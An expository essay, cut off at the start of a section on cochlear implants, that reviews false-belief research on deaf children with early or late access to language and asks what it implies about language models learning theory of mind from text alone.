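# What Language Deprivation Studies Imply About Theory of Mind Learned from Text

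## Theory of mind, language deprivation and learning from text

A homesigner is a deaf person who has no access to any established language, spoken or signed, and who communicates in gestures devised at home. Homesigners watch their relatives and neighbours, deal with them every day and make themselves understood without a language that both sides fully share. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. In its simplest form, its training is the opposite of a homesigner's experience, because it gets only text, amounting to more words than thousands of people take in over their lives, and no social interaction.

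Language deprivation and learning from text both bear on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states and to predict behaviour from them. Deaf people who acquire a full language late, or never, tend to have trouble with one part of theory of mind, reasoning about false beliefs. Language models answer many written tests of this skill correctly. One could argue that if people fail because they lack language, a machine trained on an enormous amount of it should genuinely succeed. Whether the human evidence supports this argument depends on what exactly the deaf participants lacked and how much of it text can supply.

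### Tests of false belief

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have one. Most research on theory of mind in deaf people and language models has since relied on the false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on what a person wrongly believes. The person must be mistaken for the test to work. If a man knows where his keys are, a child can predict where he will look by thinking only about the keys. If he is wrong about where they are, reasoning from the facts and reasoning from his belief give different answers.

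In the best-known form, unexpected transfer, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The right answer is the basket, but young children often say the box. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports that children typically begin to pass between the ages of three and five. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describe two control questions, about where the object really is and where it was at the beginning. A child who misses either has not followed the story, so a wrong answer about Sally is poor evidence about the child's understanding of beliefs.

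In the unexpected-contents task, the experimenter opens a Smarties tube, shows the child that it holds pencils, and asks what a friend who sees only the closed tube will think is inside.

The appearance–reality task uses an object whose looks are misleading. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) used a version that requires hardly any talking. The participant sees plates with one, two and four cookies, picks the four, tries to eat one and discovers that all four are replicas. Then a newcomer arrives who has seen none of this, and the participant bets a small sum of money on which plate the newcomer will call the best. A participant who considers the newcomer's belief bets on the four fakes, while one who goes by the facts bets on the two real cookies. Studies of deaf children have used a similar story about changed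 appearance, in which a mother admires her daughter's yellow dress and goes off to find matching ribbons. The girl then changes into another dress, and the child being tested says which ribbons the mother will bring.

Gagne and Coppola also ran an unexpected-contents test in the betting format, using a matchbox that held a key. Both tasks are low-verbal, meaning that people need little language to follow or answer them. This matters because a deaf person with little language could fail the Sally story simply by not following it.

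The false-photograph task serves as a control. Gagne and Coppola put a toy duck on a chair, took an instant photograph and laid it face down while it developed. They then swapped the duck for a toy truck and asked what the photograph would show. Like Sally's belief, the photograph no longer matches the present scene, and the participant has to remember the earlier scene while looking at the new one, but nobody in the photograph task is wrong about anything. A group that passes with photographs and fails with beliefs, as the homesigners did, therefore probably has no general difficulty with memory or outdated information. The control is imperfect because photographs and beliefs differ in two respects at once. A photograph is visible, unlike a belief, and the photograph task contrasts the participant's own earlier and present views, whereas the false-belief task contrasts the participant's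 view with another person's.

### How deaf children come to lack a language

Language deprivation means lacking full access to any language in early childhood. In *Deaf children's early sign language access*, Gale and Martin (2026) say it is caused by barriers in the child's surroundings, not by a problem with the child's ability to learn language. They say that deaf children need consistent exposure to a language before the age of five.

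Many deaf children do not get early access to language. Between 90 and 95% have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and only a small percentage of those parents become fluent. Less than 8% of deaf children regularly have fluent, two-way conversations in a natural sign language, according to *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health* (Hall, Smith and colleagues, 2018). Hearing aids and cochlear implants give many children access to speech, but *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* reports that children wait from a few months to a few years after birth for a working device and go without language in the meantime.

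One result is what deaf people call "dinner table syndrome", which means sitting with the family and watching everyone talk without knowing what they are saying. Hall and colleagues looked for it in a survey of 211 deaf adults. Of those with hearing parents, 81% recalled understanding their family's conversations with each other only sometimes, a little or never, compared with 19% of those with at least one deaf parent. The answers rely on memory, and only 21 people with a deaf parent answered the question, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. So a deaf child in a hearing home may see a quarrel at the table and never learn what either side thought had happened.

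Researchers group deaf people by when they first had access to a language. Native signers have had a sign language at home from birth, usually because a parent is deaf. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* notes that their language develops much as a spoken language does in a hearing child. Late signers, who usually have hearing parents, first get full access to a sign language after infancy, often at school, while homesigners never get full access to one.

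Much of the argument in this field rests on comparing native signers with late signers. Both are deaf and both sign, so if deafness itself caused trouble understanding false beliefs, native signers would have that trouble too. But the comparison cannot separate the effects of language from the effects of what comes with it. A child of signing parents gets vocabulary, grammar and years of easy conversation together, and a late signer misses all of these in the early years.

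Homesigners are harder to find, and the studies are small. The four whom Gagne and Coppola tested in Nicaragua were between 26 and 35 years old and had spent an average of half a year in school. They showed no social impairment and dealt readily with strangers as well as family. Their gestures even had some of the structure of a language, such as grammatical subjects. But hearing relatives used the gestures only with the homesigner, never with one another, so the homesigner could not watch other people converse in them. "Social life without language" is therefore a slightly generous description, because people without language also miss some of social life.

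### How a base model learns

A base model is a language model whose only training is to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. The process starts from a huge collection of documents, which a program cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the true token would have had a slightly higher probability. Written out, the program tries to reduce the sum, over every position *t* in the text, of

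−log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

where w_t is the token at position *t*. The penalty is close to zero when the model gave the true token a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Nothing in this procedure mentions beliefs, so any pressure to keep track of them has to come from the text. Suppose a story says that Sean put his book in a box, that Anna later moved it to a basket, and then "Sean thinks the book is in the". To predict the next word well, a model has to favour "basket" if Sean watched Anna and "box" if he was out of the room. This example comes from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which also notes that the training leaves out social interaction, experience of a physical environment, and any built-in notion of social agents.

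The strongest current models are a poor test of what text alone can teach, because companies also train them on images, and then on human feedback and tasks. The people who give the feedback have an ordinary theory of mind, and a model might learn something from their judgements that it would never have learned from text prediction alone. Trott and colleagues excluded models trained on human feedback for roughly this reason, but their main model still had extra training in following instructions, and it beat the base version by 13 percentage points. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed openly published models through their training and found a similar effect. The stages after text prediction helped most with stories in which the character is mistaken and no verb such as "thinks" gives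 a hint.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most makers of closed models do not publish a model's size, the number of tokens it was trained on or whether it had instruction training. Outsiders also have almost no way to check whether the test stories were in the training text. The study instead used 41 models with openly available parameters. That is the right choice for the question, but it means the cleanest evidence about text comes from models well behind the best ones. When they fail, a larger text-only model might still have passed.

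### Three claims that need separating

Arguments about deaf people and language models often conflate three claims. The first is that language is necessary for understanding false belief. The second is that language is sufficient for it, whatever else the learner lacks. The third is that text carries the part of language that matters, so a system loses nothing essential by learning without face-to-face conversation.

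Language deprivation studies provide evidence about whether language is necessary for theory of mind. Researchers look at which abilities fail in people who lack language but otherwise have much of what other learners have. Even a perfect result would not show that language is sufficient. A deaf child who first encounters a sign language at six and passes the Sally-Anne test some years later had sight, relatives, playmates and a human brain all along, so language may have been only the last of several things the child needed.

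Gagne and Coppola's comparison group provides a human example of the same point. It consisted of eight hearing Nicaraguan adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had little or no schooling. Only four of them passed the cookie test, and only three passed the matchbox test. At face value, a full language was not enough for theory of mind. But the task may also be at fault, because it is hard to believe that half of these working adults could not understand that a fake cookie might fool a stranger.

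The language exposure hypothesis holds that people build their ability to represent others' beliefs partly from exposure to language. Language models can help test whether such exposure is sufficient for that ability. Trott and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that if a model trained on text alone responds to what characters believe, that may undermine the claim that the ability requires innate machinery or experience outside language. They caution that people might reach the same behaviour by another route, and that a model might need far more language than any child gets.

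Neither kind of study settles the other's question. Language could be necessary for people to develop theory of mind while text is still too little for a machine, or people could manage without language while a machine can still learn about beliefs from text. Deprivation studies have implications for models only if they identify which part of language helps people develop theory of mind, and if that part is present in text.

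Trott and colleagues list several features of language that might help children develop theory of mind: verbs such as "know" and "believe", the structure of conversation, and sentential complements, which are clauses embedded under a verb, as in "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". Such a clause can be false while the whole sentence is true. Text has plenty of these verbs and clauses, but it has only records of conversations. If children learn from being misunderstood and having to correct the misunderstanding, then reading about other people's misunderstandings may be a weak substitute.

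### What each learner receives

The table sets out the inputs of five learners. Mental-state vocabulary means words or signs for mental states, such as "think", "know" and "want".

| Learner | Sight | Social interaction | Conversation | Mental-state vocabulary | Amount of language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native signer | Yes | Full | From birth, in a shared language | From birth | Probably like a hearing child's |
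| Late signer | Yes | Yes, but much family talk is out of reach | Restricted at first, fuller among signers | Late | Little in the early years, more afterwards |
| Homesigner | Yes | Daily, but family talk is out of reach | In gestures that others only partly share | No conventional signs | No established language |
| Blind hearing child | Little or none | Through sound and touch | From birth | From birth | Millions of words a year |
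| Text-only model | None | None | Written records only | Abundant | Billions to trillions of words |

The homesigner and the model differ in every column of the table, so when a homesigner fails a test that a model passes, we can't tell which of those differences explains the result.

Among the people in the table, the blind child is most like the model. Blindness takes away facial expressions, body movements and joint visual attention (looking at something together with another person), but not speech. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, call joint visual attention a critical component of social understanding. Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, made daylong recordings in the homes of 15 blind children and 15 sighted ones, most of them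 under two and a half. The two groups heard similar amounts of speech and had similar numbers of conversational turns, and the blind children heard slightly more about past, future and hypothetical events. Unlike a model in training, however, a blind child also has physical contact with other people and gets replies from them.

The last column needs the most caution. Estimates for children vary severalfold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses 2 to 7 million words a year, while *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) allows for as many as 30 to 40 million by the age of three. The entry for native signers assumes that signing families converse about as much as speaking ones. These uncertainties are tiny compared with the amount of text a model is trained on. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*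 (2025) converts the roughly 9 trillion tokens used to train one small model, LLaMA-3.2-3b, into about 821,000 years of a child's listening, at 30,000 words a day. At the BabyLM rate, it would be well over a million years.

However, words heard and tokens processed are different units. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that such comparisons may mislead, because people encounter language in a rich context while models get only raw text. A sighted child who hears "she thinks it's in the box" can often see the box and see her walking towards it.

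## How language might build an understanding of belief

Psychologists largely agree that deaf children who learn a language late also tend to pass false-belief tasks late, but they disagree about why. Some think the part of language that matters is conversation, while others think it is words such as "think" or the grammar for reporting thoughts. Other researchers argue that understanding belief is a skill adults teach children through language, or that children understand belief early and need language only to show it. All of these accounts are about children, so applying them to a learner that has only text requires inference.

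### Conversation

Children can't see beliefs, so they need another way to learn that people's beliefs differ. Peterson and Siegal (2000), in *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*, argue that children learn this through conversation. A hearing child listens to a brother complain that he thought it was Saturday, or to a mother explain why she took an umbrella. Over many such exchanges, the child learns that other people know and want different things, and that some of what they think is wrong.

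Deaf children whose parents do not sign get few of these exchanges. Peterson and Siegal cite a 1969 study in which 81% of hearing mothers complained that they could communicate with their deaf preschoolers only about things and events present at the time. A mother and child looking at the same dog can share a thought about it without much language, but they can hardly discuss a dog that the father wrongly expects to find in the garden.

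In *Language and Children's Understanding of Mental States*, Harris, de Rosnay and Pons (2005) considered all three explanations and judged the most promising to be conversation, in which people express different points of view on the same topic.

Research on hearing families gives this some support. *Mind what mother says* (2007) recorded mothers telling their preschoolers a story from a wordless picture book. Among 30 children averaging three years and nine months old, those whose mothers explained or contrasted what the characters thought did better on theory-of-mind tasks. How often mothers only mentioned thinking was unrelated to their children's scores. The pattern was the same in 24 older children. The samples are small, and mothers may explain more to children who can already follow. *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies,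 found a modest association between parents' talk about mental states and children's false-belief scores, even after allowing for the children's verbal ability.

This account's prediction for a text-only learner depends on how conversation helps children. If they benefit from hearing people express different views, text should work well, and in one respect better than talk, because a novelist can tell the reader outright that a character is mistaken. Text should work badly if children benefit from having to deal with the other person. Brown, Donelan-McCall and Dunn, whom Peterson and Siegal quote, took this second view, arguing that children become motivated to think about mistaken beliefs "not as solitary cognitive exercises, but while negotiating the social interactions" in which people share them.

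The picture-book study is weak evidence that an understanding of belief can be learned from text, since a child listening to a story is more like a reader than like someone in an argument. But the mothers chose their words for one child and could see when that child looked puzzled.

### Words for mental states

Another possibility is that children get the concept of belief by learning the words for it. Westra describes how this might work in *Talking about Minds*, though he does not hold this view himself. A child first notices simple patterns in behaviour, such as that people go back for a toy to the place where they left it. Later the child notices patterns among these patterns, such as that people who were out of the room when someone moved the toy go to the wrong place. Meanwhile adults keep saying "she thought" or "he didn't know" on these occasions. By hearing the same words used in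 cases that look quite different, the child comes to understand what the cases have in common.

Hearing an unfamiliar word like "forget" may also prompt a child to ask what it could be a label for, as de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) point out in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*. There is some evidence that vocabulary comes first. *The longitudinal relations between mental state talk and theory of mind* reports that children who had more words for thinking and knowing at age three did better on theory of mind a year later.

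The word "think" is a confusing label for a child. Someone who says "I think the game starts at seven" is talking about the game, and "I think" means little more than "probably". Most of the uses of "think" that young children hear are of this kind. The finding that mothers' bare mentions of thinking did not matter also counts against the idea that such words are enough on their own to teach children about belief.

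This account suggests that text is a good source for learning about belief, because it contains many descriptions of what people did when they forgot, guessed or assumed something. Written stories might be easier to learn from than talk, since "she thought" refers to someone's mental state more often in a novel than in conversation. A model can match the words for mental states only to other words, but that may be enough if written descriptions preserve the patterns in behaviour.

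### Clauses that can be false

A word for a mental state does not give the content of the state. De Villiers and de Villiers give the example "Miriam's friend was deluded", which does not help predict what the friend will do. "Miriam's friend thought that Miriam baked the bread" is more useful because it lets one guess whom the friend will thank. The clause "that Miriam baked the bread" is a sentential complement, and Jill de Villiers has argued for more than twenty years that complements are what allow children to reason about false beliefs.

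Her argument depends on when such sentences are true. Take "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" and call the embedded clause, "the marble is in the basket", *p*. If *p* is false, then "Sally left and the marble is in the basket" is false too, and so is "Sally knows that the marble is in the basket". But "Sally thinks that *p*" can be true or false whatever the facts about the marble:

| Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it is | "The marble is in the basket" | "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" |
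|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | Basket | True | True |
| Basket | Box | True | False |
| Box | Basket | False | True |
| Box | Box | False | False |

In the Sally-Anne story, the marble is in the box, but Sally thinks it is in the basket. The sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is therefore true, even though the clause "the marble is in the basket" is false. Sentences with "not" or "if" can also be true while containing a false clause, but these words do not present the clause as somebody's view.

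Semanticists often state the rule in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be:

"Sally thinks that *p*" is true in world *w* if and only if *p* is true in every world compatible with what Sally believes in *w*.

In the actual world, Anne has moved the marble to the box. In every world compatible with Sally's beliefs, the marble is still in the basket. So *p* is false in the actual world, but the report about Sally is true because *p* is true in all of Sally's worlds.

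The rule also explains why a belief report can become false when it describes the same thing in different words. In *With Language in Mind*, de Villiers (2021) imagines that Lizzie eats some bread on which her roommate Esmé has been growing mould for a biochemistry project. Esmé can truthfully say "My roommate ate my biochemistry project", but not "My roommate thought she ate my biochemistry project", because in the worlds compatible with Lizzie's beliefs it is ordinary bread. Children keep accepting sentences like the second one until relatively late, so a child can pass the Sally-Anne test without fully understanding belief reports.

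In de Villiers's account, children learn the grammar first with verbs of speech, because they can compare what someone said with the facts. A child hears "You said you fed the dog but you did not!" and learns that the clause after "said" can be false even though the person said it. "Think" takes the same kind of clause, so the child can treat "the marble is in the basket" as true for Sally and false for everyone else. Storing the false clause in this form lets the child work out where Sally will look.

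Three-year-olds have trouble with these clauses even when they don't need to think about anyone's mind. An experimenter tells them that a woman said she found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse, and asks what the woman said she found. They answer "mouse", although they have just heard that she said it was her slipper. They have this trouble only with clauses that can be true or false. If they hear that Anna told a boy to play in the garden but he went to sleep, they correctly report what she told him to do. But if they hear that Anna said the boy was playing in the garden when he was really asleep, they report that she said he was sleeping.

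The psychologist Josef Perner and his colleagues objected that children have difficulty with the concept of belief, not the grammar. In German, "wants" and "thinks" can take exactly the same clause, yet German children understand sentences about wanting earlier. De Villiers replied that changing the clause makes a difference even when the verb stays the same. English-speaking children do better with "Does Mom think that Bella should wash the dog?" than with "Does Mom think Bella washed the dog?" She also pointed out that in German the clause after "thinks" can have the word order of an ordinary statement, while the clause after "wants" cannot, so the two constructions are less alike than they look. Her reply shows that grammar affects how well children understand the questions, but not that it gives them the concept, since the two questions also differ in what Mom is thinking about.

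This account is the most favourable to learning from text. Writers often correct a false complement in the next sentence, as when a report gives what officials said and then what really happened. De Villiers even considers the possibility that understanding points of view consists entirely in mastering the linguistic forms. If so, a system that had fully mastered them would fully understand points of view. But she takes this idea from linguists who see grammar as part of a specifically human language faculty, and they might deny that a program that predicts words has the same grammar.

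### Theory of mind as a taught skill

Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, compare theory of mind, which they call mind reading, to reading print. Both involve getting meaning from signs, and both depend on dedicated areas of the brain. Nobody thinks that people inherit genes for reading print, so a dedicated brain area does not prove that an ability is innate. Heyes and Frith propose that adults pass mind reading on to children through verbal instruction, as they do with literacy.

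Their proposal covers only "explicit" mind reading, which people use when they stop to work out what someone thinks. They accept that infants have automatic expectations about what people will do, but argue that different mechanisms produce these. One reason they give is that automatic mind reading in adults makes no demands on executive function (the mental control used to hold back a response or keep several things in mind). The explicit kind takes years of teaching. An adult directs the child's attention to signs that the child can almost interpret, perhaps a frown or a hesitation, and explains in conversation what they mean.

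If adults teach mind reading, the age at which children learn it should vary between cultures, and it does. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, cites studies in which children in Hong Kong did not pass false belief tasks until about six and Samoan children until about eight. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes this variability as a problem for the view that mind reading is purely a product of biological evolution. But according to Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, the analogy between mind reading and reading print rests partly on the claim that the two are equally diverse across cultures. Differences in timing may not be enough to support that claim, because Samoan children do eventually pass, whereas many societies have had no writing at all.

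Whether a text-only learner could acquire the skill depends on how much of the teaching survives in writing. The explanations survive very well, in novels, advice columns and children's books that spell out why a character was upset. The rest of the method is lost, because a text cannot be timed to the moment when its reader is close to understanding something. A writer who describes a frown has also already picked it out as worth noticing, so the reader does not have to. Heyes and Frith also assume that children have inborn "start-up kits", which a model would lack.

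*How is mindreading really like reading*, a 2019 commentary on Heyes's work, argues that the hard part of mind reading is finding the relevant inference, and that culture's main contribution may be an apprenticeship in thinking like a mind reader. This view is more favorable to learning from text, since fiction contains many worked examples of such inferences, though an apprentice normally also gets to try some and be corrected.

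### An early concept and a late answer

Nativists about theory of mind hold that people are born with the means to represent beliefs. They cite experiments in which where infants look seems to depend on what another person believes, but they then have to explain why three-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne test. They usually answer that the test overloads young children, who have to hold back their own knowledge of where the marble is. Westra, himself a nativist, thinks this answer is incomplete because it does not explain why social experience affects the age at which children pass.

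On his account, the child knows what Sally believes but misunderstands the question. People rarely mention beliefs when they explain what someone did. They say, for example, that Sally opened the cookie jar because she wanted a cookie, and leave out that she believed there were cookies in it. In one study, mothers telling stories from picture books referred to desires about twice as often as to beliefs. A three-year-old has therefore learned that beliefs are an unlikely topic of conversation. When the experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble, the child takes this as a request to help Sally find it, and points to the box. After more conversations about beliefs, the child realises that the question could be about Sally's mistaken belief.

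Small changes to the question affect how well children do, as Westra's account predicts. In 1991, Michael Siegal, who later co-authored the conversation account, and a colleague found that three-year-olds tended to pass if the experimenter asked where Sally would look *first*. In another experiment, four-year-olds watched a game of hide-and-seek and judged whether a puppet was right to say things like "Dora thinks Swiper is behind the toy box". They did better when the experimenters added a second seeker with a different belief. If the children had been struggling because of overload, having to keep track of another person's belief should have made them do worse.

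A test without words is harder for Westra to explain. Call and Tomasello had an adult see which of two boxes a sticker went into and then leave the room. A second adult swapped the boxes, and the first adult came back and pointed to the wrong one. The children had no question to misread and they wanted the sticker, yet they performed about the same as on the ordinary test. Westra replies that this task is much more complicated than the Sally story because the child has to keep track of a sticker whose location the child never saw. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on the overload explanation that he finds insufficient elsewhere.

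Peterson and Siegal thought deaf children were evidence against nativism. Late signers have no known damage to any brain mechanism for theory of mind, they get along normally with deaf classmates, and they became deaf for many different reasons. This is a good argument against the idea that a damaged mechanism causes their failures, but not against Westra's view that nothing is damaged and late signers have missed years of talk about beliefs.

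If Westra is right, we can learn almost nothing about models from studies of language deprivation. Late signers would have had the concept of belief all along, and would later have learned through language to recognize when people are asking about beliefs. A model has not inherited the concept, so it would have to build one from text, which on this view no human has ever had to do. A model could also end up as the reverse of Westra's three-year-old, having learned from text how to answer such questions correctly without representing anyone's belief.

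### Evidence from hearing children

Hearing children, like native signers, usually get vocabulary, grammar and conversation together, so it is hard to tell which helps them understand belief. In 2007 Milligan, Astington and Dack published a meta-analysis of 104 studies with 8,891 children under seven. As de Villiers and de Villiers summarise it, understanding single words accounted for 12% of the variation in false-belief scores, semantics for 23%, general language for 27% and syntax for 29%. Memory for complements, the skill that the slipper question tests, accounted for 44%.

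The figure for complements is high, but it comes from comparatively few studies. The percentages also overlap, because a child who is good with complements usually has a large vocabulary as well, and age inflates all of them, because older children do better on all the measures. Westra reports that once the meta-analysis controlled for age, language accounted for only about 10% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32, and no single aspect of language had a special role beyond general ability. For comparison, Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children, and Westra quotes their correlation as 0.22 after controlling for both age and verbal ability.

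In a 2017 meta-analysis, 18 studies had measured both complements and general language, and in ten of them general language better explained children's performance on false-belief tasks. Six of those ten studied children learning Cantonese or Korean, where verbs can themselves mark a belief as false. Cantonese has almost no visible marking of complements, and children learning it do not seem to need them to pass false-belief tasks. Complements may therefore be one good way for a language to express false belief, while other languages use vocabulary. That would suit a text-only learner, since it is exposed to both.

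De Villiers and de Villiers designed their 2025 study to separate these influences. They tested 258 preschoolers in Texas and Florida twice, at average ages of 4.6 and 5.1 years. About 90% of the children came from low-income families. Each time, the children answered 14 false-belief questions, six of which needed little language. In one of these six, a picture story shows a boy's fishing rod bending. The child lifts a flap, finds a boot on the hook, and chooses a fish, a boot or a bird to go in the boy's thought bubble. The average score rose from 5.90 to 8.98.

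The researchers also tested vocabulary, morphosyntax (grammar such as word endings) and complements. They measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response, with a game in which children obey a nice bird and ignore a naughty dragon. They then tested which scores at the start of the year predicted false-belief scores at the end, after allowing for age, sex, the preschool's curriculum and earlier false-belief scores. Inhibitory control accounted for a further 3% of the variation, and the three language measures for another 7.1%. Vocabulary had a standardised coefficient of 0.26, so children who scored one standard deviation higher on vocabulary tended to score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the later false-belief tests. The coefficient for complements was 0.14, and morphosyntax added nothing.

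When the researchers used the language scores from the end of the year instead, the figure was higher for complements (0.31) than for vocabulary (0.20). They conclude that vocabulary and inhibitory control help children get started, and that complements matter most after that. But vocabulary was the better predictor of later scores, and the advantage for complements comes from tests given at the same point in the year, so it can't show which skill came first. A child who has just understood false belief may find the complement questions easier for that reason.

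*A longitudinal study of complement clauses and false belief* followed 45 English-speaking children and found that skill with complements and understanding of "think" and "know" each predicted later false-belief scores. Earlier false-belief scores also predicted later skill with complements. Experiments that teach children complements test cause and effect more directly.

The 2025 study also provides some evidence that conversation helps children understand belief. Some preschools were randomly assigned to a new curriculum with many books and more talk about emotions. Children in those preschools averaged 9.25 on the final false-belief questions, compared with 7.63 for the others, though the comparison group had only 43 children.

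Conversation may help children understand belief by improving their grammar. De Villiers and de Villiers describe an Australian study that tested 91 children twice over a year. Children whose mothers talked more about mental states did better on false-belief tests, but the children's own skill with complements accounted for all of this effect. If that is right, conversation helps because of the sentences it contains, and text contains those sentences too. However, the Australian children had all heard these sentences from people talking to them.

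## Deaf children with early and late access to language

Deaf children first get access to a full language at very different ages, so researchers can compare them to see how much the timing matters.

Peterson and Siegal published the first study of theory of mind in deaf children in 1995. They tested 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children with a mean age of 10 years and 7 months. Each child watched two versions of the Sally-Anne story, acted out with toys, while an interpreter combined signs with clearly visible speech. Meristo and Surian report that the children had normal non-verbal intelligence, but only 35% passed both versions. If the children had simply guessed between the two hiding places, 25% would be expected to pass both. The deaf children did worse than children with Down's syndrome had done in earlier research, and about as well as autistic children.

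Only two of the 26 children had deaf parents who signed, and both did well. Peterson and Siegal followed up in 1999 with 59 deaf children, including 11 native signers. The children took the Sally-Anne task, the Smarties task and the story about the yellow dress, and they passed a task only if they also answered its control questions.

| Group | Children | Mean age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
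| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf children who used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Autistic children | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

Teachers rated the current language skills of the three deaf groups about equally. This suggests that the late signers' trouble came from what they had missed earlier, though a teacher's rating on a five-point scale is a rough measure. The children who used speech had milder hearing loss than the others, so they probably followed more of the conversation at home.

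The native signers were more than twice as old as the hearing children, so their similar scores don't show that they had learned about false beliefs on time. A French study by Courtin and Melot, which Peterson and Siegal include in a table of 11 studies, is better evidence about timing. Its 13 native signers averaged 5.4 years old, yet did better than deaf children from hearing homes, who averaged 7.5.

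Peterson and Siegal also gave late signers the false-photograph task. In one experiment, they closely matched the wording of the photograph and belief questions and let the children answer without speaking or signing. The late signers scored above chance on the photograph questions but not on the belief questions, while hearing four-year-olds answered nearly all of both correctly. The late signers' difficulty, like the homesigners', was therefore more specific to beliefs.

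### Signed and spoken language

These early studies do not show whether late signers had trouble because they signed or because they learned a language late. Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight, some of whom used American Sign Language and others spoken English. Children with hearing parents were behind in theory of mind whichever language they used, while those with deaf parents performed identically to 42 hearing children of the same age.

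The deaf children of hearing parents were behind on both low-verbal and ordinary tasks. Vocabulary and understanding of complements each predicted success on both kinds of task when the other was held constant. Jill de Villiers, the main advocate of the complement account, co-wrote the study, but the result gives equal support to the view that words matter. It can't show that either skill came first, because the researchers did not follow the children over time.

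*Signposts to Development* (Woolfe, Want and Siegal, 2002) reports two studies, with 100 and 39 participants, using theory of mind tasks that required little language and included pictures of thoughts. Late signers showed a delay in theory of mind, while native signers did not.

The wider literature shows the same pattern, though less uniformly. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 papers, 88 of which compared deaf people with hearing people. In 57 of the 88, the hearing group did better. The other 31 found no difference or mixed results, but many of these tested deaf people with early access to language. Ten included native signers, and eight included children who had received cochlear implants early.

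Forty papers compared deaf groups with one another, and 27 of these found differences. In 14, people with deaf parents did better than people with hearing parents, and in 13, people from hearing families did better if they had gained access to sign or speech earlier. These counts don't measure how large the differences were. They also give every paper equal weight, so a study that found no difference because it had only a dozen children counts as much as one with hundreds.

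### The part played by school

*Language Access and Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Meristo, Falkman and colleagues, 2007) compared deaf children in bilingual schools, which taught in both a sign language and a spoken one, with deaf children in oralist schools, which taught in speech that many of the children had to lip-read. The comparison tested whether an early start in language is enough. If it is, native signers should do well in either kind of school.

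The first experiment involved 97 deaf Italian children aged 4 to 12, 56 of them native signers and 41 late signers. Children whose schools used sign language did better than those in oralist schools. The second experiment involved 61 deaf children aged 7 to 16 in Estonia and Sweden. All of them preferred to sign, their teachers considered them fluent, and the researchers tested them in their own sign language. The eight tasks ranged from ordinary false-belief tests to harder stories, such as one in which a character criticises a birthday present without realising that the listener gave it.

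| Group | Language of teaching | Children | Mean age | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing children | Speech | 26 | 10 years 9 months | 82% |
| Native signers, Estonia | Sign and speech | 11 | 12 years 10 months | 82% |
| Native signers, Estonia | Speech | 13 | 11 years 9 months | 56% |
| Late signers, Estonia | Sign and speech | 16 | 12 years 1 month | 56% |
| Late signers, Sweden | Sign and speech | 21 | 12 years 4 months | 62% |

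Both groups of native signers had signed with their parents from birth, so the age at which they learned language can't explain the 26-percentage-point gap between them. The obvious difference was that those in bilingual schools could follow what teachers and classmates said all day, while those in oralist schools often could not. The late signers in bilingual schools, who had little language at first and fluent signing at school later, scored about the same as the native signers in oralist schools. By about age 12, only the deaf children who had been able to converse easily both at home and at school did as well as hearing children.

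The result therefore supports the conversation account. A native signer in an oralist school already has the vocabulary and grammar of a full language from home. If those were enough, attending a school where conversation is difficult should matter much less. Meristo's thesis, *Mental representation and language access*, also concludes that children need continuous access to fluent conversation with the people closest to them. But the children in oralist schools had difficulty both following other people's conversations and taking part in them. This distinction matters for learning from text because a reader can follow conversations but can't take part in them.

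There are other possible explanations. The two groups of native signers had only 24 children in total, and the children were not randomly assigned to schools. Deaf parents who choose a bilingual school may differ from those who don't, and the schools may have differed in quality as well as language. The differences between groups remained, however, after the researchers controlled for age and non-verbal ability. Many of the tasks were advanced, so the children in oralist schools may have understood false belief but had less practice applying it to complicated stories.

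### Children with cochlear implants

A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly and can give a deaf child access to speech. If late language causes the delay in theory of mind, children who get implants earlier should be less delayed.

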